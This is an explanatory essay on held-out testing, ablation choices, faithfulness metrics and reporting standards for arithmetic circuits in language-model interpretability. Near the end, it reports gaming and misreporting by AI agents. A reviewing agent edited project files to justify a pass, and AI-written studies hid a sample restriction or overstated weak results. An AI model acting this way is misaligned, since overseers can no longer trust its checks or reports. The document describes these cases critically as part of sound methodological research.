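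## Which problems should be held back, and what must the circuit do on them?

A search for a circuit selects the parts of the model that scored highest on the search prompts, and some of those scores are high by luck. Suppose 1,000 connections have no average effect on addition, but each one's effect varies between sums with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a researcher averages each connection's effect over ten sums, the scores will have a standard error of about 0.16, and the highest of the 1,000 will typically be about 0.5. She will get 0.5 again if she remeasures that connection on the same ten sums, but its expected effect on ten new sums is zero.

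A search on 36+59 alone keeps the parts that preserve the answer 95, so running the finished circuit on 36+59 shows only that the search worked.

Held-out sums lose their value as a test if the researcher uses them to make choices, for example by trying twenty cut-offs and reporting the one that does best on them. Mueller and colleagues therefore divide the addition questions in their MIB benchmark into four sets: 34,400 for finding circuits, 4,920 for tuning the method, and two test sets of 1,000. One test set is private, so researchers have to submit their circuits for scoring.

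A random split can also leak near-duplicates between sets. The sum 59+36 has the same numbers and total as 36+59, and a dataset with several wordings may have "36+59=" in one set and "What is 36 plus 59?" in another. It is safer to keep both orders and all wordings of a pair in the same set, along with their counterfactuals.

### Six tests, from weak to strong

| Held-out test | Prompts in the search | Prompts in the test | What a pass supports |
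|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs of numbers | 36+59, 41+17 and others | 12+33 | The circuit works for this template and range |
| New ranges | Numbers from 0 to 49 | 72+85, 136+259 | It also works for larger numbers |
| Carrying | Sums without a carry, such as 32+45 | 36+59 | It handles both kinds of sum |
| New wordings | "36+59=" | "What is the sum of 36 and 59?" | It also works for direct questions |
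| Word problems and code | Symbols and direct questions | A story about 36 apples and 59 more; a short program | It works for addition in many forms |
| Inputs chosen to break it | Any of the above | The cases where circuit and model differ most | It has no large failures in the range searched |

The order is only approximate, because a circuit could work in a new wording and still fail on longer numbers.

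Testing a circuit on new pairs of numbers is easy to pass because each number has usually appeared in other sums used to find the circuit. In a search on 400 random two-digit sums, for example, 36 will be the first number in about four. A stricter test withholds every sum containing certain numbers, so a circuit made of parts that each handle particular numbers would fail.

Held-back problems from a new number range should start where the model might change its method. According to Nikankin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B reads each number up to 1,000 as one token. The answer to 636+459, which is 1,095, therefore takes more than one token, and a circuit found on shorter answers could fail there even if it adds correctly. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun found that circuits for number lengths in the same family shared many parts, and some were contained in others. Adding a one-digit number to an eight-digit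 number belonged to a different family from adding a two-digit number to it, so even one extra digit can be a demanding test.

Sun also suggests dividing addition into sums with and without a carry. Of the 10,000 two-digit sums, 45 per cent carry a 1 from the units to the tens. A circuit that never carried would be right on the other 55 per cent and exactly 10 too low on the rest. Scoring each digit separately would reveal this pattern, which an overall accuracy of 55 per cent would not. Baeumel and colleagues' results partly support treating the digits separately, since their neuron groups for different digits overlapped by less than 2 per cent at strict cut-offs.

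A test of new wordings should hold back whole wordings, not just some of the sums in each. Mueller and colleagues do this for IOI, the name-completion task, where the four sets share no templates, names, places or objects. They describe no such separation for arithmetic. A good score on their arithmetic test set therefore supports a claim about similar questions, but not one about unfamiliar wordings or longer numbers.

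Writing the numbers as words is a harder change than rephrasing the question. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 2,000 additions and subtractions written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent for digits, 36.4 per cent for English, 17.9 per cent for Spanish and 6.8 per cent for Italian. For each format, they took the top 1 per cent of MLP neurons at the last token. The sets for digits and English words had an average Jaccard index of 0.145, so they shared about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets would have an index of about 0.005.

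Word problems and code are even harder for a circuit found on symbolic problems. Testing the attention heads and the late neurons separately helps, because the neurons may still work when the heads that carry the numbers do not.

The last test is a direct search for failures. For two-digit addition, a researcher can run the circuit and the full model on all 10,000 sums and see what the worst disagreements have in common. With longer numbers she has to guess where to look, for example at sums with zeros, repeated digits or several carries in a row, such as 4,567+5,433.

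The researcher should also vary the counterfactuals. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested a circuit that completes Python documentation, seven of its ten worst cases used the same counterfactual, which contained a parameter named "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt did not contain it. If the researcher repairs her circuit after finding a failure like this, she needs new prompts to test the repair.

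### Circuits built from correct answers

Nikankin and colleagues filtered out wrong answers to reduce noise and to exclude parts of the model not responsible for correct answers. Mueller and colleagues do the same in part of their benchmark, where the model must get both the prompt and its counterfactual right. The share of pairs this filter removes depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96 per cent of the benchmark's additions correctly and Gemma 2 2B answered 65 per cent. If errors on the two prompts were independent, the filter would keep about 92 per cent of the pairs for Llama and 42 per cent for Gemma.

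Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly biases the sample towards easier ones. Suppose a model solves 98 per cent of two-digit sums without a carry from the units and 60 per cent of those with one. Filtering would reduce the share of sums with a carry from 45 to 33 per cent and remove the ones that are hardest for the model. Researchers should at least report how many prompts they dropped and what kinds.

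The dropped prompts make a useful test set. If the model answers 36+59 with 85, a faithful circuit should also give 85. A circuit that gives the correct answer, 95, describes the model less accurately, even though it is better at addition. Mueller and colleagues use one score for how well a circuit does the task and another for how closely it matches the full model, including the parts that make the model's answers worse.

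The search also has to work on wrong answers. A search that measures support for the correct answer finds the parts that favour 95, even when the model says 85. de Varda and colleagues avoid this by using the model's own answers. They pair each problem with a version that has the plus and minus signs swapped, such as 44+22 and 44−22, record the model's answer to each, and compute

preference = log P(answer to the first problem) − log P(answer to the second problem)

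They measure this on both prompts and rescale it so that it equals 1 on the original and 0 on the swapped version. If the model answers 44+22 with 68, the method looks for the neurons that led to 68.

This let them study formats in which the models were mostly wrong. For each problem written in words, they added up the attribution scores of the neurons that mattered most for problems written in digits. The models almost always got problems with low totals wrong, and got those with high totals right more often but still not reliably. The median correlation between the total and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. Actual patching gave similar results, with much weaker correlations for random neurons from the same layers.

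Some errors on number words therefore seem to occur when the model makes little use of the neurons it uses for digits. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token explained about as much of the variation in correctness as its use of these neurons did for English, and considerably more for Spanish and Italian.

In the same model, de Varda and colleagues identified one set of neurons from 1,600 correct answers to problems written in digits and another from 400 incorrect ones. The first set predicted success on problems written in number words, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38, while the second hardly did, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. This suggests that different neurons matter when the model goes wrong, so a circuit built after filtering out failures may not explain them. However, the second set came from a quarter as many prompts, so some of the difference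 could be noise. Repeating the search with 400 correct answers would help test this.

Errors also need to be compared with correct answers to similarly hard problems. Nikankin and colleagues compared random correct and incorrect answers, so the incorrect group may have contained harder problems. Pairing each wrong answer with a right one of similar size and with the same carries would reduce this difference in difficulty.

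### Keeping the circuit, removing it, and fair baselines

A faithfulness score on held-out prompts tests whether the circuit is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, researchers do the reverse and ablate only the circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The circuit's share must be between 40 and 60 per cent.
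- **Independence:** after the researchers remove the circuit, the remaining network's scores should have no relation to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections on random paths added to it.

Researchers applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two came from tiny networks compiled from written programs, so the true circuits were known. Another, the induction circuit, continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

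| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the four circuits found in trained models passed all three tests, and the two from GPT-2 small, a real language model, passed none. The equivalence test can be misleading, though. If the right answer's lead were 4 in the full model and 3.99 in the circuit on every sum, the circuit would fail because the model always did better. A circuit that was far too strong on half the sums and far too weak on the other half would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss one.

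The minimality failures are easier to interpret. The researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Even random circuits this large are easy to beat, because a circuit fails if it lacks one essential part. If ten connections are essential, a circuit that includes each connection with 90 per cent probability has all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Beating random circuits of equal size is therefore a minimum requirement.

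Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. However, on IOI and greater-than, replacing the whole model's activations with counterfactual ones did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This didn't happen when the activations were replaced with zeros. The amount of damage alone is therefore a poor measure of a circuit.

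A circuit for another task is a more demanding baseline than a random one, because it also contains parts that the model uses heavily. Removing another task's heads and blocks can harm a task almost as much as removing its own. To test a claim about addition, a researcher could remove equally large circuits for subtraction and IOI. If removing the IOI circuit harms performance on held-out sums as much as removing the addition circuit, the addition circuit probably consists largely of general-purpose parts. If only removing the subtraction circuit does as much harm, the parts it shares with the addition circuit may be used for arithmetic in general.

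### How the ablation changes the score

The score on any of these tests depends on how the researchers remove the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed seven earlier studies and found no two used the same procedure. They then re-examined the IOI circuit, originally reported to be 87 per cent faithful. The original test replaced whole components outside the circuit with averages, at the token positions the circuit did not specify.

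| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use activations from a counterfactual prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the averages | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

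The circuit was the same throughout. Miller and colleagues note that the people who found it would have had much less confidence in a score above 100 per cent or below zero, and might have chosen different connections.

The scores also varied greatly between prompts. The middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Small divisors probably explain the outliers, but not the wide middle range.

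Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a compiled network that reports the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, so under that ablation the connection has to be included. Both circuits are correct for their own type of ablation. When the researchers ran the search with the same type of ablation used to define the reference circuit, all three automatic methods they tested recovered that circuit perfectly.

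The same issue arises with 36+59. If the ablated activations are replaced with those from 36+58, a circuit only has to explain how the model handles the difference between the two sums. If they are replaced with zeros, the circuit would also need the parts that recognise a sum. A held-out test should normally use the same ablation as the search. A second test with another ablation is also useful, as long as the researcher reports both results.

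### What later benchmarks changed

MIB, released in 2025, addresses several of these problems. It sets one counterfactual for each prompt, so all methods are tested on the same pairs. It also measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, so a researcher can't pick the size that looks best. One of its two scores averages the gap between the circuit's faithfulness and the ideal of 1 across these sizes. On arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits found with EAP-IG had an average gap of 0.00 to two decimal places, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

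This is a strong result, but the score gives little weight to small circuits. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 1 per cent and 1 from 2 per cent upwards would still have an average gap of only about 0.015. The arithmetic results for circuits also come from one model, because Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits and GPT-2 small can't do the sums.

Using the same counterfactuals for every method makes the methods comparable, but the results still depend on which counterfactuals are chosen. Mueller and colleagues used counterfactuals with random numbers in their main arithmetic tests. They also provide six more specific kinds, which change one digit of one number or change whether the sum carries. Repeating a test with these would show whether a circuit that works for random changes also works for a change in the carry.

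Later in 2025, researchers entered new methods in a competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports particularly good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. These methods address instability in the search for a circuit more than the choice of test prompts.

### Predicting the answer after an intervention

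The most demanding test requires the researcher to predict the new answer that a particular change to the model will produce, such as 32 instead of 42. Few explanations allow such a specific prediction, whereas damaging almost any important part of a model can lower its accuracy.

Mueller and colleagues used this approach to test whether models add by carrying the 1. For example, 17+25 has a carry and 30+47 does not. If a particular group of activations represents the carry, inserting its values from 30+47 into the run on 17+25 should remove only the carry, and the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

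The researchers trained several methods to find activations, or combinations of activations, that behaved like this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method produced the predicted answer in 65 per cent of tests at its best layer and 54 per cent on average across layers. An intervention that did nothing would have scored about 25 per cent, because the two sums had the same carry in about a quarter of the tests. In Gemma 2 2B, no method exceeded 44 per cent, and the researchers judged the results to be no better than chance. The researchers also tested whether models answering simple multiple-choice questions represent the position of the correct option, and there the best method scored 91 to 100 per cent at its best layer.

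The models may have no separate representation of the carry, or may represent it in a form these methods can't isolate. A model that combines a rough estimate of the sum with an exact final digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, might add without a separate representation of the carry. Llama 3.1 8B is also the model in which circuits for arithmetic matched the full model almost perfectly. A researcher could find a highly faithful circuit for addition in that model, describe it as carrying the 1, and discover the mistake only by testing predictions of the model's answers when the carry changes.

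## What reporting standards have been proposed, and what do they guarantee?

Readers of a circuit paper can rarely rerun its experiments, so they depend on what the researchers report. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) note in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard system for auditing its experiments. Other researchers have proposed a minimum stability score, a mathematical guarantee, automated code checks and several sets of written criteria. None of these proposals sets a minimum number of distinct prompts, so a study of one sum can satisfy some of them without providing evidence about other sums.

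### A minimum overlap between circuits

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the circuits from at least 100 bootstrap redraws have a mean Jaccard index above 0.8. This threshold is tentative, and a circuit that misses it isn't disqualified, but researchers should warn readers that its structure may be unreliable. They also ask researchers to report how much the circuit's error varies, justify their settings, and test how the circuit changes with the counterfactual.

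This threshold is hard to meet with an ordinary dataset. Only one of the paper's own eight combinations of model and task met it under the bootstrap, and that circuit had a single connection. The threshold is meaningless for a dataset that contains only 36+59, because the search returns the same circuit 100 times and the mean index is a perfect 1. The result would be the same if twenty low-temperature runs of 36+59 were recorded as twenty rows.

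Two prompts are hardly better than one. Suppose the circuits for 36+59 and 12+33 are the same size and have no connections in common, and a search on both prompts returns half of each. A redraw contains both sums half the time, only the first a quarter of the time, and only the second a quarter of the time. Two redraws therefore match 37.5 per cent of the time, and the mean index is about 0.54. That is higher than the Llama models scored on IOI, the name-completion task, even though the two circuits share no connections.

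With a very large dataset, the score can also be high because averages over thousands of prompts change little between redraws, even if half of the prompts use one mechanism and half use another. A stable circuit can also be a poor description of the model. When Méloux and colleagues drew fresh datasets for subject-verb agreement, the circuits in Llama 3.2 1B had a mean index of 0.80 but disagreed with the full model on 77 per cent of prompts.

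The standard should therefore require a minimum number of distinct prompts, and the circuit's size and error should be reported next to the score. A reasonable starting point would be 97 prompts, which give a 10 per cent margin on a typical exact effect.

### A guarantee against changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee that a limited number of changes to the dataset won't overturn the decision to include a connection. Their method works with any search algorithm:

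1. Delete each prompt at random with a fixed probability p, and search for a circuit using the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Include a connection if a statistical test shows that the search would select it in more than a share τ of such subsamples, for example 90 per cent.
4. Exclude it if the search would reject it in more than that share. Otherwise make no decision, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

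The guarantee depends on deleting most of the prompts. If p is 0.95, a changed prompt survives in only 5 per cent of subsamples, so it can't affect the other 95 per cent. The number of changes that the guarantee covers is called the radius:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ at 0.9 and p at 0.95, the radius is 9. Nine changes can affect at most 37 per cent of the subsamples, so a connection that the search selected in 90 per cent of them would still appear in at least 53 per cent. A change can add, remove or replace any prompt, and the new prompt can be anything.

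Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same within this radius, but their proof shows only that a majority of subsamples would still support each decision. That majority may no longer exceed τ. In the example, support for a connection could fall from 90 to 53 per cent. Researchers who repeated the procedure on the changed dataset would then make no decision on that connection, and it would disappear from the circuit.

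They tested the method on image classifiers and one language model, GPT-2 small, using 100 prompts per task to find the circuits. The ordinary circuits came from the gradient method EAP-IG. The harder prompts in the table contain distracting text.

| Task and test prompts | Ordinary circuit: accuracy, share of connections | Certified circuit: accuracy, share of connections | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
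| IOI, similar prompts | 100%, 30% | 100%, 12.9% | 9 |
| IOI, harder prompts | 99%, 80% | 100%, 48.7% | 8 |
| Longer IOI, similar prompts | 100%, 20% | 100%, 12.5% | 42 |
| Longer IOI, harder prompts | 85%, 30% | 91%, 29.7% | 42 |
| Greater-than, similar prompts | 100%, 4% | 100%, 1.0% | 50 |
| Greater-than, harder prompts | 100%, 4% | 100%, 0.8% | 59 |

The certified circuits were usually much smaller and at least as accurate. But the researchers tried nine combinations of p and τ and reported the most accurate one for each row, so the results are somewhat optimistic. They expect the method to work on larger language models but have not tested it on any. The task closest to addition is their version of greater-than, where the answer is the next year, such as 1800 after 1799.

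The largest radii come from a deletion rate of 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt in each subsample when the dataset has 100. About 37 per cent of subsamples would contain no prompts. If the search returned an empty circuit for these, no connection could appear in more than 63 per cent of subsamples, so none could pass even the lowest threshold of 85 per cent. The published algorithm has no rule for empty subsamples. If the software redraws them, the proof does not apply as written, because it assumes that every prompt is deleted independently.

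Redrawing empty subsamples could also produce a false certificate for a single-prompt dataset. If the dataset contained only 36+59, every subsample would be identical, so the vote on each connection would be unanimous. The formula for the radius doesn't include the size of the dataset, so it could still give a radius of 9, even though a single change could replace the entire dataset.

Even a valid certificate covers only r changes. For 100 sums written in symbols and a radius of r = 9, the guarantee covers replacing up to nine sums with word problems, but not all 100.

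The image results show why stability and accuracy are not enough. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, one full model was right 7 per cent of the time, while its certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time, so the circuits did not behave like the model. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles.

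### Checking papers by running their code

Reviewers usually judge a paper from its text. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that also runs the code. It works through three checklists:

- Coherence covers whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the main results have error bars or statistical tests.
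- Reproducibility covers whether the code runs and is correct, and whether a fresh attempt, made without access to the original report, gives results within 5 per cent of the original ones.
- Generalisability covers whether the finding holds on a new model and a new input, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

Of 30 interpretability projects assessed with the checklists, more than 90 per cent failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence check. The most common coherence failure was a lack of adequate error bars or statistical tests, which also affected 80 per cent of projects. The code did not follow the plan in 23 per cent of projects, and the same share did not justify important choices.

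AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects, so these figures are not estimates for published research. All 20 failed the check on statistical uncertainty, compared with four of the ten written by people. Bai and colleagues also scored strictly, running each check three times and counting a project as failing if it failed any run. A sound project with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly failing a given check on each run would fail at least one of three independent runs 27 per cent of the time.

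A reproducibility failure doesn't necessarily mean the result was wrong. The checklist includes duplicated code, and the agent agreed with human judges on that item for only 30 to 40 per cent of projects.

Some failures were more serious. One AI-written study of how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave a higher correlation of 0.72. Another study concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance.

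The agent and the human judges agreed on more than 80 per cent of checks. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that the judges identified and 51 that they had missed. The judges were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one judge. In early runs, the agent sometimes changed a project's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to those files.

The generalisability checks are too weak to support a circuit claim. A finding passes the check on new inputs if it holds for at least one example, and the agent can try up to three times to find one. A study of 36+59 could therefore pass by showing that its finding also holds for 12+33. If each attempt used one random sum, a circuit that worked on only half of all sums would pass 87.5 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't guarantee quality, and consider failures more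 informative because they identify specific problems to fix.

### Written criteria

The most detailed criteria are on a website called Mechanistic Validity, last updated in May 2026. The site lists no author or institution, so its criteria have no authority beyond their arguments. *Criterion E5 — Robustness* covers new prompts, other model sizes and held-out tasks. For a circuit found with 15 templates, it suggests testing 15 new ones with different names, verbs and sentence structures. It describes testing only on the original templates as the common failure.

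The criterion's thresholds are less convincing. A claim must pass all three kinds of test to meet the criterion, but researchers need to report only one. One threshold is a correlation of at least 0.8 between scores on different families of prompts, but the correlation would still be 1 if every score on the new prompts were half the original. The site also has a criterion called "scope honesty", which requires researchers to say when a conclusion extends beyond the evidence. A study of one prompt can meet that criterion by limiting its claim to that prompt.

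Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five properties that could stay the same when a finding carries over to another model: a component's function, its position in the model, when it develops during training, how it interacts with other components, and its geometry. He tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia model. The heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied more. A claim that two models have "the same" circuit should therefore specify in what respect. The framework doesn't establish whether a finding carries over to new prompts in the same model.

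Two other proposals concern how researchers state a claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions it needs, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false. None of the ten papers in their initial audit had a section devoted to such assumptions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a causal claim as an average over a stated population of tests, including the pairs of prompts and the components. A study of 36+59 with one counterfactual would therefore have to state that its population contains only one pair of prompts.

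### The case against fixed thresholds

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) finds that the work needed to certify that a circuit's score exceeds a threshold grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true score and the threshold. By that rule, showing that a circuit with a true score of 0.81 exceeds 0.8 would take about 100 times as much work as showing it for a circuit with a true score of 0.9.

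The computing time also depends on the search method. Gradient methods give each prompt its own scores, so software can calculate them once and then average them over any number of redraws. Anani and colleagues used a similar shortcut for image classifiers, and 1,000 subsamples took only 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search. A method that deletes connections one at a time has no such shortcut. Each of Makou and colleagues' searches took about ten hours on one processor, so 1,000 searches would take about 10,000 processor-hours. Lan and colleagues expect exhaustive testing to be impractical for the largest models.

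Fixed thresholds are also a poor fit for exploratory work, because requiring stability across prompts before publication might have discouraged useful first steps such as Anthropic's graph of 36+59. Lan and colleagues take this objection seriously and want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A sensible compromise is to match the requirement to the claim, so that a study of one prompt needs a stability score only if it describes "the circuit" for addition.

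Once a threshold affects what gets published, researchers have a reason to aim for it. They could reach 0.8 by using near-identical prompts or by shrinking a circuit to one connection that always appears. They could also make the circuit very large, since two random circuits that each contain 90 per cent of a model's connections would have a Jaccard index of about 0.82.

Committing to a test in advance makes selective reporting harder. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes that researchers register their prediction before generating the test data, then test it blind on models they have not used. Publishing several results together also helps, because a high overlap is less impressive when the reported circuit size is 90 per cent. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* also reject a single summary score, because circuits with equal scores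 can have very different strengths and weaknesses.

### What to report

Reporting the details behind a result takes far less work than meeting a threshold, and exploratory studies can do it too. The right-hand column gives possible entries for an imaginary study of 36+59.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and range | The exact claim and the inputs it covers | Replacing one head's output lowers the lead of 95 over 94 by 1.5 on this prompt |
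| Prompts | The number of distinct prompts, how the researchers chose them, and the counterfactuals | One prompt, with 36+58 as the counterfactual |
| Templates | The number of wordings and their text | One: "a+b=" |
| Exclusions | Prompts tried or dropped, and why | Eleven other sums tried and dropped because their results were harder to interpret |
| Temperature | The temperature, and whether effects use logits or probabilities | Zero; effects measured on logits |
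| Repeats | Runs per prompt, counted separately from prompts | Twenty identical runs, counted as one prompt |
| Held-out results | Results on new sums and new wordings, including failures | None |
| Variation | The spread across prompts, repeated searches and analysis settings | Unknown across prompts; the effect was 1.1 with a second counterfactual |
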